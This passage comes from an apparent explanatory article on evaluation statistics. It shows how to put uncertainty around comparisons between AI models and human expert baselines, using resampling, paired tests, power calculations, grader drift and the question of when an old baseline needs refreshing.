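The standard error is then 7.6 points, and the interval runs from 40% to 70%. The simple figure of 4.5 points was about 40% too small. This mistake seems to be common in tests of models too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

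An evaluator can avoid these formulas by resampling. A computer draws 12 chemists at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this a thousand times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty from the choice of chemists. Each draw must take a chemist with all their attempts, not a single attempt. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the same principle to repeated answers to one question.

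*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models can predict the reasoning of particular people, shows how uncertainty in the scores can limit a claim. Its evaluators calculated an interval for each score by resampling their 54 participants and repeating the whole analysis each time. On one task, humans clearly scored higher, because the lower limit of their interval (80.9) was above the best model's upper limit (72.7). On the other, the intervals overlapped, so the evaluators didn't claim a difference. The human score came from only 13 people, who retook the test after two weeks to show how consistent they were.

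The error bars for BioMysteryBench come from resampling within each problem, so they measure how much a model's score varies from run to run, but not how much it depends on which questions Anthropic collected. For the 23 unsolved questions, the choice of questions alone could give a standard error of up to about 10 points.

### Does the model really lead?

An interval around the chemists' score isn't quite the right test of whether the model is better, because the model's score is uncertain too. With 26 right answers out of 40, it has a standard error of 7.5 points. If the two errors were unrelated, the standard error of the 10-point lead would be

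√(7.6² + 7.5²) = 10.7 points.

The errors are related, however, because the chemists and the model worked on the same spectra, so an easy set would raise both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this. For each spectrum, the evaluator subtracts the share of chemists who were right from the model's result (1 or 0), then averages the 40 differences.

Pairing helps more when people and the model find the same tasks hard. Suppose the invented model solves 11 of the 14 spectra that all three chemists solved, 5 of the 10 that none of them solved, and 10 of the remaining 16. The relationship is weak, so the standard error falls only slightly, to 9.7 points. The 95% interval for the model's lead runs from −9 to 29 points. Pairing often helps more when an evaluator compares two models. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*,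 it can make a test several times more powerful.

The invented study is therefore too small to show that the model is better than the chemists. With four times as many chemists and spectra, the interval around a 10-point lead would only just exclude zero. The evaluator would need about 90 chemists and 300 spectra for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size. McCaslin and colleagues recommend doing such power calculations before recruitment. After doing them here, an evaluator might settle for a less ambitious claim.

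If the evaluator compares several models with the same 12 chemists, any error in the chemists' baseline also affects every comparison. A baseline that is 8 points too low by chance will make every model look 8 points better relative to the chemists, so leads by ten models are much weaker evidence than leads in ten separate studies would be.

### Do graders keep the same standard?

When a task has no answer key, the human score also depends on how strict the graders were at the time. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually about three weeks apart. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from the researcher's field. The human-written idea was the same both times, but the researchers didn't know it would be repeated.

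The average rating of the unchanged ideas rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance and doesn't establish that researchers in general became more generous.

It provides much better evidence that individual researchers are inconsistent. The agreement between a person's two ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. A single rating had a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a person's rating of an idea would have to change by 4.4 points before an evaluator could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

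Random inconsistency mostly averages out over many ratings, but a shift that affects all the graders does not. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first set of ratings to select AI ideas that the researchers should like better. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, which many studies would report as an improvement, but the unchanged ideas gained even more. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea turned the 0.29 gain into a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

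A safe conclusion is that the study can't distinguish better ideas from more generous ratings. Zhang and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the improvement disappeared, because the interval still includes a real gain of up to 0.45 points. On average, nearly half of the AI ideas were the same in both rounds, which limited how much the selection could improve.

An evaluator has the same problem when graders score the experts' plans in March and a new model's plans in September. The evaluator can fix this by keeping the experts' plans and having the graders score them again, mixed in with the model's. Repeating a few plans within the set would also show how consistent each grader is. A new version of an AI grader should also rescore the experts' plans alongside the model's, since it may be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

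### When is a baseline too old to reuse?

Collecting a new baseline for every model would be expensive and is often unnecessary. Whether one is needed depends on which conditions have changed since the experts did the tasks.

| What has changed | What the evaluator should redo |
|---|---|
| The graders or the marking scheme | Regrade the saved expert outputs alongside the model's |
| The questions or the answer format | Collect new expert attempts at the changed questions |
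| The answers are now public | Write new tasks and collect new attempts |
| Experts now use a better AI system | Repeat the aided condition |
| Ordinary search results now include AI answers | Keep the old score for experts with search but without AI, and block the AI answers in any new sessions |

Even if none of these conditions has changed, an unaided baseline slowly goes out of date as experts' skills and ordinary software change.

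The size of the gap also affects whether an old baseline is good enough. Anthropic still compares new models with an expert average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. It updated how it runs the test before testing Mythos 5.1, and that alone moved Opus 5 from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 from 56% to 59%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, about 36 points above the experts, so a change of 3 or 4 points doesn't affect who is ahead, though it could remove most of a 5-point lead.

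If the gap is small, the evaluator can test a few new experts to see whether the old score still holds, but a very small check can give false reassurance. A score from four new chemists with ten spectra each would have a standard error of about 11 points, so the check would reliably detect only a very large change from the invented 55%. It could easily miss a change of 10 points, which would be enough to erase the model's lead.
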